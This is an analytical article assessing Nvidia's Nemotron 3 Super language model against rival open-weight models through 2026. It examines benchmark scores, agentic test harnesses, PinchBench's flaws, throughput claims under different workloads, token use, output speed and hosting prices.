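The index gives equal weight to four categories (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability), VentureBeat reported. Before Super came out, version 4.0 of the index had already dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three of the seven tests in Nvidia's knowledge and reasoning comparison. The best models scored so well on the old tests that the index could hardly separate them, and the change lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below.

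Super scores three points higher than GPT-OSS on the index. Half of the index measures agents and coding, so this lead is consistent with their even record on Nvidia's other tests. Qwen scores six points higher than Super, which is consistent with Nvidia's table.

Nvidia's comparison has no model from DeepSeek. The current one in March 2026 was DeepSeek V3.2, which Artificial Analysis dates to 1 December 2025. Its reasoning version scored 42 on the same index version, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). The architecture has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, 5.6 and 2.9 times as many as Super. (Some listings give 685 billion, probably because they count DeepSeek's own multi-token prediction module.)

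Super trailed the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 by six points, a respectable result in isolation. But Qwen3.5-122B matched DeepSeek V3.2 with less than a fifth of the total parameters, so Super wasn't the most capable model of its size even in the week it appeared.

### From March to December 2026

The table shows scores on version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis used until mid-June. The parameter counts are in billions.

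| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index 4.0 | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 52 | April 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 55 | 48 | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 13 | 47 | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 37 | 42 | April 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 | 10 | 42 | March 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6 | 12.7 | 36 | March 2026 |

Six weeks after Super's release, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 points higher with about the same number of active parameters. Its weights take up more than twice as much memory at equal precision, so it isn't a direct substitute on small servers.

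Nvidia's larger model, Ultra, followed in June. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gives it a score of 47.7 with NVFP4 weights and 48.2 with BF16, the highest of any American open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 led all open-weight models with 53.9. By then, Google's Gemma 4 31B had also passed Super, scoring 39.2 with about a quarter of Super's total parameters. Despite its larger size, Ultra scored 3% on CritPt, the same as Super.

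Later scores use different scales. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which dropped IFBench and gave half the weight to three updated agentic tests. *NVIDIA has just released the first Nemotron 3.5 model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), from August, lists Super at 26, GPT-OSS-120B at 24 and Nano at 15. All three scored 9 or 10 points lower than in the spring because the test had become harder. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with a quarter of Super's parameters, scored 24, and the similarly sized Qwen3.6-35B scored 32.

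Another version followed in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test material to 40% to make it harder for developers to train for the test. Version 5.0.1, in use by December, has nine components. It keeps only one of the knowledge and reasoning tests in Nvidia's March table, a 1,000-question selection from HLE.

Nvidia replaced Super in October with Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia's *Open From Data Center to Desktop* describes the new model's accuracy as comparable to the company's largest reasoning model, with about a fifth of the parameters. That claim is about agentic and visual tasks, so it doesn't show how much the model's knowledge improved.

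The evidence for languages is clearer. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia trained Super's successor on a further 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them in Indian languages. Scores on five Indian-language tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose by 5 to 10 points, and scores did not fall on the English tests Nvidia checked. The finished successor also beat Super on five of six Indian-language measures. Artificial Analysis now marks Super as deprecated and suggests the successor instead.

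To compare models across these changes, Artificial Analysis has a separate measure, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. It uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. In the simplest form of the theory, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If some models were evaluated on both an old test and a new one, their results link the two, so even models with no tests in common can be placed on the same scale.

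Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the Intelligence Index on 3 December 2026. According to Simon Willison, it scored 55 when it came out in October, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. This score isn't comparable with Super's 36 from March, because the index changed several times in between. The two models also aren't alternatives for the same hardware. Kimi K3, the version before K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Artificial Analysis (2026), about 23 times as many as Super.

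## Agentic task scores

Agentic tasks require a model to take a series of actions. The tester usually judges the outcome of the whole series, such as whether a program now works.

A language model can only write text, so it needs a harness to act. The harness gives the model a list of tools and instructions for calling them, runs the calls, returns the results and controls when the run stops. In *WildClawBench* (2026), a set of 60 long tasks, the harness connects the model to a command line, web browser, files, email and calendar. Scores depend on both the model and the harness, because harnesses differ in their instructions, how much of a long output they show and the format they require for editing a file. For example, a model that learned to edit by replacing one passage with another may make mistakes when it has to write a patch.

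### One SWE-Bench item, from bug report to test result

SWE-Bench consists of real problems from open-source software projects. Nvidia used SWE-Bench Verified, a selection of 500 that human reviewers had checked. A hypothetical item about a calendar library might go like this:

1. The harness starts an isolated computer environment containing the library as it was before its developers fixed the bug.
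2. The model reads the bug report, which says that adding one month to 31 January crashes the program.
3. It searches the files for the function that adds months, reads the code and writes a short script that reproduces the crash.
4. It changes the function so that a date past the end of a month becomes the last day of that month. The script now gives 28 February.
5. The harness collects the changed lines as a patch.
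6. The tester applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some failed before the developers' fix and must now pass. Others, such as adding a month to 15 January, passed before and must still pass.

The model gets credit only if all these tests pass. A patch that turned 31 January into 3 March, by counting 31 days into February, would fail even if the bug report didn't say which date was right.

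### SWE-Bench results by harness

The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, gives these percentages of solved problems:

| Harness | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 60.5 | 66.4 | 41.9 |
| OpenCode | 59.2 | 67.4 | |
| Codex | 53.7 | 61.2 | |

Super scores 6.7 points lower with Codex than with OpenHands, a difference of about 34 of the 500 problems, and Qwen scores 5.2 points lower. Super with OpenHands and Qwen with Codex are less than a point apart, so the choice of harness matters about as much here as the choice between the two models.

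Super did worse with Codex even though Nvidia had included Codex's tool format in its reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that Super's successor improved with Codex, which suggests that more training of the right kind helps.

Nvidia calls Super competitive with Qwen "on some harnesses", but Qwen leads on all three, by 5.9 to 8.2 points. Super's score of 60.47% is consistent with 907 successes in 1,500 attempts, or three attempts per problem. With 500 problems, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a 5.9-point gap on one harness would leave some doubt about Qwen's lead. Qwen's lead on all three harnesses reduces that doubt, although they all use the same problems.

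Super's lead of almost 19 points over GPT-OSS is less reliable. OpenAI's own model card lists 62.4% for GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, in a different setup, so much of Super's lead may reflect how poorly GPT-OSS works with OpenHands. The same caution applies to SWE-Bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. Super scored 45.8% on it with OpenHands, compared with 30.8% for GPT-OSS.

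Nvidia's report also labels the 60.47 score inconsistently. The main comparison lists 60.47 as the OpenHands score and 59.20 as the OpenCode score, but the quantization table lists 60.47 as the OpenCode score. According to the caption of the report's opening chart, Nvidia used OpenHands for SWE-Bench, so the quantization table is probably mislabeled. The discrepancy matters little because the two scores differ by only 1.3 points.

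SWE-Bench Verified has since lost much of its value. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI explained in February that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, as the test in the 3 March example would have done if the report had left the date open. The best models are also close to the maximum score. A list compiled by Digital Applied (2026) on 16 June has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, which leaves 25 problems unsolved. The benchmark can still separate models that score between 40% and 70%, but exposure in training may have helped some of them more than others.

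### Command lines, customer service and web search

These are Nvidia's other agentic scores, in percent:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, hard subset | 25.8 | 26.8 | 24.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 31.0 | 37.5 | 18.7 |
| TauBench V2, airline | 56.3 | 66.0 | 49.2 |
| TauBench V2, retail | 62.8 | 62.6 | 67.8 |
| TauBench V2, telecom | 64.4 | 95.0 | 66.0 |
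| TauBench V2, average | 61.2 | 74.5 | 61.0 |
| BrowseComp with search | 31.3 | | 33.9 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 41.8 | | 38.3 |

In Terminal-Bench, an agent completes tasks on a command line, such as compiling a program or repairing a server's settings, and software checks the result. The hard subset has 48 tasks. Super's score of 25.78% is consistent with 99 successes in 384 attempts, or eight attempts per task. The three models' scores are within 2.8 points of each other, a gap equivalent to slightly more than one task.

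The models' scores are further apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Super is 12.3 points ahead of GPT-OSS and 6.5 behind Qwen. The test has 89 tasks, so Qwen's lead over Super is about six tasks. Nvidia ran it with Harbor, software for running agents in containers.

BrowseComp tests how well a model finds facts that take many web searches to locate. Super scores 2.6 points below GPT-OSS, and Nvidia gives no score for Qwen. Nvidia modelled its browsing tool on the one OpenAI released with GPT-OSS, which may have favoured GPT-OSS. Nvidia also ran the test without context management, such as summarising or deleting old search results when the history grows long, so Super might score higher with it.

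In BIRD, a model turns a question into a database query, and software checks whether the query returns the right data. Super leads GPT-OSS by 3.6 points on 1,534 questions, a large enough set that the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But writing one query takes much less planning than repairing a program.

### The telecom gap

TauBench V2 simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the company's rules and use its software. Super and Qwen are level on retail, but Qwen leads by 9.8 points on airline and 30.6 on telecom. Telecom accounts for about 10 of the 13.4 points between their averages. Telecom has 114 tasks, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

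One possible reason is that the models were tested differently. Nvidia tested Super with the benchmark's default prompt but used rivals' official scores where they existed, so Qwen's 95.0 may come from a different prompt or simulated customer. Outside testing supports Super's score. Design for Online lists 67.8% for Super on τ²-Bench, another name for TauBench V2, and credits its data to Hugging Face and Artificial Analysis, whose index uses the telecom part of the benchmark. Qwen's score is the unusual one, since GPT-OSS also scores in the mid-sixties.

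Another explanation may be that in the telecom tasks the customer can act too, for example by changing settings on a phone that the agent can't reach. The agent has to tell the customer what to do, ask what happened and work out the next step. Nvidia trained Super on simulated customer conversations, but its description of the training doesn't mention customers with tools of their own. If Qwen practiced with such customers, that could have given it an advantage.

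Qwen's training may also have contained tasks very similar to the test. The benchmark's designers generated the telecom tasks by combining a limited set of faults, so a model that has learned the repair procedure could solve nearly all of them. Qwen's score of 95 is consistent with this explanation but isn't evidence that Alibaba trained on such tasks.

Nvidia still hasn't closed the gap. Nemotron 3.5 Super scores 73.2% on telecom, about 9 points more than its predecessor. It gained 20 points on the airline part, though the two models may have been tested on slightly different versions. More agentic training in general hasn't removed whatever holds the Nemotron models back on telecom. Running all three models with the same prompt and simulated customer would at least show how much of the gap comes from the setup.

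### PinchBench and "best open model in its class"

For its headline agentic result, Nvidia chose PinchBench, which tests models as the "brain" of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Super scored 85.6%, "making it the best open model in its class". *Open-Source Speed Demon* gives the scores of its competitors:

| Model | Total parameters | PinchBench, % | Super's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
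| Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6 billion | 85.6 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 84.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 84.5 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 84.1 | 1.5 |

Kilo Code, which sells a hosted version of OpenClaw, made the benchmark to help its customers choose a model. According to Kilo's *PinchBench v2*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then showed the benchmark in a keynote and presented Super as the top open-weight model for OpenClaw.

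The first version of PinchBench had only 23 tasks, which Kilo's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* lists. The easiest is replying to a greeting. Others include creating a calendar file, sorting emails by urgency, summarising a PDF and writing a script that fetches the weather. Software grades some tasks by checking files and tool calls, Claude Opus grades others against a list of criteria, and some tasks use both methods. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a harder benchmark for the same assistant, rates PinchBench as requiring little specialist knowledge.

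Each task is worth 4.3 points, so Super's lead over Kimi is less than a fifth of one task's points. The tester chooses how often to repeat each task, and Nvidia doesn't say in its post how many runs its score covers. With three runs, failing one task completely in one run would lower the total by 1.4 points, enough to put Super behind both Kimi and Qwen.

An anonymous blog, OpenClaw Report, shows how one flawed task could decide the ranking. It reported an average of 84.7% for Super and described three of its runs. Super scored 100% on setting up project folders and creating calendar events, but failed to generate an image. The grader still gave it 27% on the image task for writing a good prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 and most other models got zero. That partial credit adds 1.2 points to Super's total score, more than its lead over Kimi or Qwen. Because the blog is anonymous, its figures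 deserve some caution.

The same blog reports that the harness had a large effect on Super's score. The model's average fell from 84.7% to 79.4% when it ran through an intermediary service that changed its reasoning settings. This drop is more than three times Super's lead over GLM-5.

Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here*, from May 2026, acknowledges several faults in the first version. The leaderboard averaged only the tasks a tester had completed, so someone who ran a single easy task could beat someone who ran all 23. At least one task was nearly impossible. Grading sometimes began before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning. Nvidia says its score covers the full set of tasks, so the averaging fault doesn't affect it, but the grading error could have. The PinchBench release notes date the first stable version to 17 March, six days after Nvidia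 published its result.

Rankings also depended on whether they used a model's best run or its average. By late March, Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on PinchBench* listed GLM-5 with a best score of 86.4% and an average of 80.3%, and GPT-5.4 with a best score of 90.5% and an average of 81.6%. GLM-5's best run was above Super's headline score, but its average was well below it. Anyone can submit results, so a model's average may include runs with poor settings, and a model that people test often has more chances of a lucky best run.

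Version 2 has 148 tasks, reports how much scores vary and uses Claude Haiku, a smaller model, as the default judge. Its scores aren't comparable with Super's 85.6%, and version 2 scores may not be comparable with each other. For example, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026, appendix), a report on a small model from another developer, used Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge and allowed three hours per task.

Later results for the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning show that a one-point gap means little. Nvidia reports 83.9% for the BF16 version and 84.8% for the 4-bit version, while an Nvidia post reproduced by traeai gives Lightning 86.4% on the public leaderboard. The three scores span 2.5 points. The 4-bit version's 0.9-point advantage is probably not a real gain from quantization, yet it is larger than Super's lead over Kimi. The post ranks Nemotron 3 Ultra first and Lightning in the top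 four among open-weight models, so Super no longer holds first place.

Super tied with much larger models on PinchBench, which is a good result for its size. This supports the claim that Super was among the better open models for simple assistant tasks, but not that it was the best. The tie is weak evidence about difficult work, because Qwen's clear leads on software repair and customer service disappear on PinchBench.

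ShellBench, a harder test of the same assistant, leaves much more room for improvement. The OpenClaw Foundation released it on 24 November 2026, with 100 everyday tasks in cluttered folders of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that agents with leading models fail to complete about four in ten tasks. Goodtech's *ShellBench* reports a best score of 62.5%, from 12 models and 53,100 runs, and that open-source harnesses beat Anthropic's Claude Code. With that many runs, ShellBench can measure small differences between models and harnesses far better than PinchBench's first version could.

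### Independent results

Super scored 29% on Terminal-Bench Hard in Artificial Analysis's test at launch, slightly above the 25.8% Nvidia reported. The benchmark has so few tasks that this difference could be due to chance. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to have chosen unusually favourable settings for this test.

On GDPval-AA, the office-work test in its index, Artificial Analysis gave Super a rating of 1027. The rating uses the Elo system from chess, based on comparisons between two models' work on the same task. The expected share of wins for model A against model B is:

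P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

With a rating of 1027, Super should beat a model rated 1000 about 54% of the time, and a model rated 1227 should beat Super about 76% of the time. The rating only measures performance relative to other models, not the percentage of tasks completed. Artificial Analysis says Super is significantly better at agentic work than Nano and the previous Super.

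Super also did well on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark with 1,150 tasks and 512 tools, in which agents coordinate several business systems. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Nemotron 3 Super Tops The Open-Source AI Model Chart* reported that it came first among open models, completing about a quarter of the tasks for a score of 27.3. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked below it, and GPT-OSS-120B was fifth. Nvidia supplied the figures, so the report isn't independent confirmation. But the test has 50 times as many tasks as PinchBench's first version, and scores are low enough to leave room for differences between models. The result is therefore better evidence than PinchBench that Super can compete with larger open models at routine business work.

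### The same size seven months later

Nemotron 3.5 Super, the successor to Nemotron 3 Super, scores 71.1% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with Super's 60.5%. This is also above all three of Qwen3.5-122B's results from March. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, it scores 67.7%, compared with Super's 45.8%. It scores 51.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test of software repair. Nvidia says this is higher than the score of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 4.6 times as many active parameters.

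The gain on command-line work is even larger. The successor scores 60.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, nearly twice Super's 31.0% on version 2.0. The changes between versions probably don't account for a difference of almost 30 points. Super's March scores were therefore well below what a model of this size and general design could achieve with better training.

Nvidia also raised the successor's scores without changing its weights, by running several agents on the same task and having the model check their work. Its score rose from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks. The method needs more computation per task, so these scores shouldn't be compared with those of a single agent.

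Even the later results are quite noisy. On GDPval, the office-work test that GDPval-AA is based on, the successor scored 50.0% in BF16 and 55.7% in NVFP4, a gap that could be mostly due to chance or inconsistent judging.

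## Throughput compared with rival open models

In its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia claims that the model has up to 2.2 times the throughput of GPT-OSS-120B and up to 7.5 times that of Qwen3.5-122B. Artificial Analysis tested the same three models at launch and found ratios of about 1.1 and 1.7. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because the two tests used very different workloads.

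### Throughput, output speed and cost per task

Throughput is the number of tokens per second that one processor produces for all its users together, and it largely determines the operator's cost per token. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Serving more users at once raises throughput but lowers output speed. The developer zhujun98 measured this by running the NVFP4 version on a B200, with prompts of about 350 tokens and answers of 256.

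| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 589 | 156 | 0.12 s |
| 16 | 1,725 | 115 | 0.15 s |
| 64 | 4,000 | 71 | 0.47 s |

With 64 requests instead of four, the chip produced 6.8 times as many tokens, but each user's text arrived at less than half the speed. Both 4,000 and 156 tokens per second can therefore be accurate figures for the same model on the same chip.

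Neither number says what a finished piece of work costs. That also depends on how many tokens the model needs and how often it succeeds:

finished tasks per processor-hour = 3,600 × throughput × success rate / tokens per attempt

A fast model that reasons at great length can cost more per task than a slower, terser one.

### Nvidia's test

Nvidia gave each model 8,000 tokens of input and had it write 64,000 tokens on B200 chips. It measured throughput in two serving programs, vLLM and its own TensorRT-LLM, and kept the better result for each model. The opening chart of *Nemotron 3 Super* shows the results relative to GPT-OSS-120B:

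| Model | Format of the weights | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVFP4 (4-bit) | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MXFP4 (4-bit) | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | BF16 (16-bit) | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | BF16 (16-bit) | 0.3 |

The 7.5-fold lead comes from comparing the first row with the last, which sets a 4-bit Nemotron against a 16-bit Qwen. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that with both models in BF16, the lead is only about twofold. (Rounding in the chart allows anything from about 1.8 to 2.3.) The remaining factor of about 3.7 comes from switching Nemotron from BF16 to NVFP4. If Qwen also ran in 4 bits, the lead would probably be far below 7.5.

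The comparison with GPT-OSS is fairer because both models had 4-bit weights. Nemotron's 2.2x lead in throughput is impressive, since it uses more than twice as many active parameters as GPT-OSS, which has about 5 billion. But in BF16, Nemotron was 40% slower than GPT-OSS, so the lead depends on a chip that handles NVFP4 well.

Nvidia doesn't say whether it used multi-token prediction (MTP) in these tests. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the paper on its larger model, Nvidia ran every model with and without speculative decoding where possible and took the better result, and it may have done the same for Super. But MTP probably accounts for little of the 7.5-fold throughput advantage over Qwen3.5, because Qwen3.5 also has an MTP module and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM setup for maximum throughput leaves MTP off.

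### The Artificial Analysis test

Artificial Analysis used 50,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output to simulate document processing, code analysis or an agent with a moderately long history. It ran the models on eight B200s with eight users per chip, used only vLLM, turned speculative decoding off and didn't tune the settings much for any one model. Nemotron in NVFP4 had 11% higher throughput per chip than GPT-OSS in MXFP4. Qwen, again in BF16, had 40% lower throughput than Nemotron, so Nemotron was about 1.7 times as fast (1 / 0.6).

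| | Nvidia | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 8,000 | 50,000 |
| Output tokens | 64,000 | 2,000 |
| Users per chip | not stated | 8 |
| Serving software | better of vLLM and TensorRT-LLM | vLLM |
| Speculative decoding | not stated | off |
| Nemotron relative to GPT-OSS-120B | 2.2 | 1.11 |
| Nemotron relative to Qwen3.5-122B | 7.5 | 1.67 |

### Why 7.5 became 1.7

The two tests' results probably differ mainly because of their mix of input and output. Output made up 89% of the tokens in Nvidia's test and 4% in the other test. When a model reads a long prompt, the chip mostly does arithmetic, and Nemotron has no size advantage there because it uses 12.7 billion parameters per token, compared with Qwen's 10 billion. Its small KV cache and 4-bit weights help most when it generates output, because memory matters more at that stage.

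The number of users matters too, because it decides whether spare memory is worth anything. Two B200s have about 360 GB of memory. If the software may use 90% of this, as in Artificial Analysis' settings, Qwen's 250 GB of BF16 weights leave about 74 GB for the users' caches. Nemotron's 80 GB leave about 244 GB. A conversation in Nvidia's test ends at 72,000 tokens, and at that length there is room for roughly 40 Qwen conversations or more than 600 Nemotron ones. (This assumes a 16-bit cache for Qwen and an 8-bit one for Nemotron, and ignores working memory and Qwen's own recurrent state.)

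A server would hit other limits well before 600 conversations, but it could still serve far more users with Nemotron. Larger batches let the chip produce more tokens each time it reads the weights. Artificial Analysis fixed the load at 16 users for each pair of chips. Both models fit easily at that load, so most of Nemotron's spare memory went unused.

Qwen ran in BF16, a 16-bit format, in both tests. This gave Nemotron an advantage each time, so it can't by itself explain why the results differ. However, the benefit of a smaller format can vary. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that NVFP4 gave that model up to 7.5 times the throughput of BF16 on an image task, with each user guaranteed 150 tokens per second. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports a factor of 2.43 for Super's successor on an agentic workload.

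Software also accounts for some of the difference, though nobody outside Nvidia can say how much. Because Nvidia took the better of two programs, it could use TensorRT-LLM, which it develops itself.

A real agent's workload probably falls between the two tests. Artificial Analysis turned off prefix caching, which lets a server reuse earlier work when a new request starts with the same text. With caching on, the server would normally have processed most of an agent's 50,000-token history on the previous turn, so it would spend a larger share of its time generating output. That suits Nemotron, although its Mamba layers make such reuse harder.

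### Tests with Qwen in 4 bits

Marie (2026), in *The Fastest and Cheapest 120B LLM?*, ran both models in NVFP4 on B200s, which removes the main objection to the other two tests. The weights were almost the same size, 80.4 GB for Nemotron and 82.9 GB for Qwen. Marie found that Nemotron still generated text significantly faster and used a smaller cache.

Some of that lead came from software. Marie ran Nemotron with MTP, drafting five tokens at a time, but couldn't get MTP to work with the Qwen files. Another 4-bit version of Qwen did support it but crashed when many requests arrived together. Alibaba hadn't released an NVFP4 version of its own, so Marie had to use one made by a member of the public. For anyone choosing a model in April 2026 these were real drawbacks of Qwen, but they don't tell us much about its design, and later software could fix them. (A cloud company, Verda, sponsored the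 computing time. It rents out chips and has no obvious stake in which model wins.)

*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a later Nvidia report, compares throughput at the same lengths used for Super, 8,000 tokens in and 64,000 out, but with every model in NVFP4. Ultra's throughput was only 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5-397B. That ratio doesn't apply directly to Super. Ultra has more than three times as many active parameters as the Qwen model, which slows it down, but Nvidia ran Ultra in TensorRT-LLM and the rivals in vLLM, which may have helped Ultra.

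*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that Super's successor reaches 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5-122B and 1.90 times that of the newer Qwen3.8 Flash-Next when serving agents interactively. The abstract doesn't give Qwen's number format. If Qwen ran in 4 bits, the entire 2.34-fold lead comes from the model and its software. If it ran in BF16, the lead is about the same as the 2.43-fold speedup Nemotron gets from NVFP4 alone, and Nemotron would have no lead at equal precision.

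About twice the throughput of Qwen3.5-122B is a reasonable guess for Nemotron 3 Super on long outputs at equal precision, based mainly on Nvidia's own BF16 results. The lead is probably smaller for long inputs with short answers, where Nemotron had only 1.7 times Qwen's throughput even when Qwen ran in BF16.

### Token use

Nemotron 3 Super generated 110 million output tokens when Artificial Analysis ran the Intelligence Index. This was about 40% more than GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, which implies about 79 million for GPT-OSS. Nano had used about a quarter more than Super. Two much stronger proprietary models, GPT-5.4 (120 million) and Claude Opus 4.6 (160 million), also used more than Super at their highest settings.

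The extra tokens can cancel out a lead in throughput. Suppose GPT-OSS produces 1,000 tokens per second on a chip and needs 10,000 tokens per task. It gets through 360 tasks an hour. With the 11% lead from the Artificial Analysis test, Nemotron produces 1,110 tokens per second, but it needs 14,000 per task:

3,600 × 1,110 / 14,000 ≈ 285 tasks per hour

That is about 0.8 times as many (1.11 / 1.4), so Nemotron would cost roughly a quarter more per task on the same hardware.

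This calculation is only an illustration, because its two ratios come from different kinds of work. The 11% comes from a test that consisted almost entirely of processing input, while the 40% counts only output. The index also contains many short questions with long reasoning, which look more like Nvidia's test. With Nvidia's ratio of 2.2, Nemotron would complete 1.6 times as many tasks as GPT-OSS in the same time. Nemotron needs a throughput ratio of 1.4 to break even, which lies between the two test results.

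The example also counts all attempts, including failed ones. On SWE-Bench with OpenHands, Nvidia reported success rates of 60.5% for Nemotron and 41.9% for GPT-OSS. If those rates applied here, Nemotron would solve about 172 tasks an hour and GPT-OSS about 151. GPT-OSS would solve about 225 at the 62.4% rate OpenAI reported from its own setup. Developers would need to measure token use and success rates on their own tasks, since either can change which model solves more tasks an hour.

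Marie found that Nemotron reached similar accuracy to Qwen with far fewer tokens, for example on the mathematics test AIME25. On the science test GPQA Diamond, however, Qwen tended to stop reasoning at around 32,000 tokens, while Nemotron sometimes used about 120,000. A limit on reasoning tokens may therefore be worthwhile even for a model that usually uses few.

### Output speed, March to December 2026

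At launch, Nemotron 3 Super was unusually fast for individual users. Artificial Analysis measured up to 484 tokens per second from companies hosting the model, using 10,000-token prompts. *Open-Source Speed Demon* gives 442 tokens per second for Nemotron, 278 for GPT-OSS-120B and 266 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Date | Host | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | fastest at launch | 484 |
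| May 2026 | Lightning AI | 509 |
| May 2026 | Nebius | 172 |
| May 2026 | CoreWeave | 154 |
| 1 December 2026 | overall figure | 187 |

The May figures are Artificial Analysis measurements quoted by DeepInfra, a competing host. The fastest host served the same model more than three times as fast as the slowest. An earlier DeepInfra post reports a similar spread, from 145 to 499, with DeepInfra at 459.

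Artificial Analysis listed 187 tokens per second on 1 December. The model itself hasn't become slower, but Lightning AI is no longer among the three hosts that Artificial Analysis tracks, and those three may use different hardware or serve more users per chip. Early speeds often come from a few hosts trying to impress, so they are a poor basis for planning.

Users of a reasoning model also have to wait while it generates reasoning tokens. In May, CoreWeave returned its first token in 0.98 seconds and Lightning AI in 1.15, but the first token of the answer took 13.9 seconds from CoreWeave and 5.1 from Lightning AI. The answer times fit the wait for the first token plus the time to generate 2,000 reasoning tokens at each host's speed. In December, the typical wait for an answer from Nemotron 3 Super was 8.6 seconds, compared with a median of 4.5 for open-weight models of similar size.

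Artificial Analysis estimates the time for a whole task as output tokens divided by output speed, plus the time tools take to run. If a task takes GPT-OSS 10,000 tokens and Nemotron 14,000, GPT-OSS would finish writing in 36 seconds and Nemotron in 32, at their launch speeds of 278 and 442 tokens per second. Nemotron's longer reasoning therefore offsets most of its 59% speed advantage. By June, hosts typically served GPT-OSS at a little under 400 tokens per second, which would cut its writing time to about 25 seconds. If the tools add a minute for either model, few users would notice the difference.

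### Prices

The median price has hardly moved. *Open-Source Speed Demon* gave about $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens at launch. By December the median was $0.30 and $0.90. Hosts differ much more. The table applies the late-November prices in Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* to one request of each shape from the throughput tests:

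| Host | Price per million tokens, input / output | 50,000 in, 2,000 out | 8,000 in, 64,000 out | Wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | $0.075 / $0.40 | 0.5 cents | 2.6 cents | 4.8 s |
| Nebius | $0.30 / $0.90 | 1.7 cents | 6.0 cents | 6.2 s |
| Crusoe (FP8) | $0.30 / $2.40 | 2.0 cents | 15.6 cents | 21.3 s |

Crusoe costs 18% more than Nebius for the long document but 2.6 times as much for the long answer. DeepInfra is the cheapest for both and the quickest to answer, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean faster service.

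Agents resend much of their history, and many hosts charge less for input they have already processed. Artificial Analysis also publishes a blended price, which assumes that 70% of tokens are repeated input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. This price is $0.11 per million tokens for DeepInfra, $0.19 for Nebius and $0.40 for Crusoe. Judging by these figures, Nebius seems to charge about $0.06 per million repeated tokens, while DeepInfra seems to give no discount for them. DeepInfra's price advantage therefore shrinks for an agent that mostly resends its own history.

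Even for a single model, a faster provider can cost more. For Ultra, Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists an average of 2.9 minutes and $3.16 per index task with CoreWeave, compared with 5.9 minutes and $1.56 with DeepInfra. Nebius was slower and more expensive than either, at 6.8 minutes and $5.70.

### DeepSeek

Nvidia published no throughput test of Super against a DeepSeek model. Ultra's headline comparison was with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, so it didn't include DeepSeek either.

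The closest independent evidence is on output speed. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) reported that hosts generally served large models from DeepSeek and Moonshot at 50 to 100 tokens per second. That month, the slowest of the three hosts in the table served Super at 154 tokens per second. But DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro use three to four times as many parameters per token as Super. Super should be faster for that reason alone, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Nvidia's design is more efficient.

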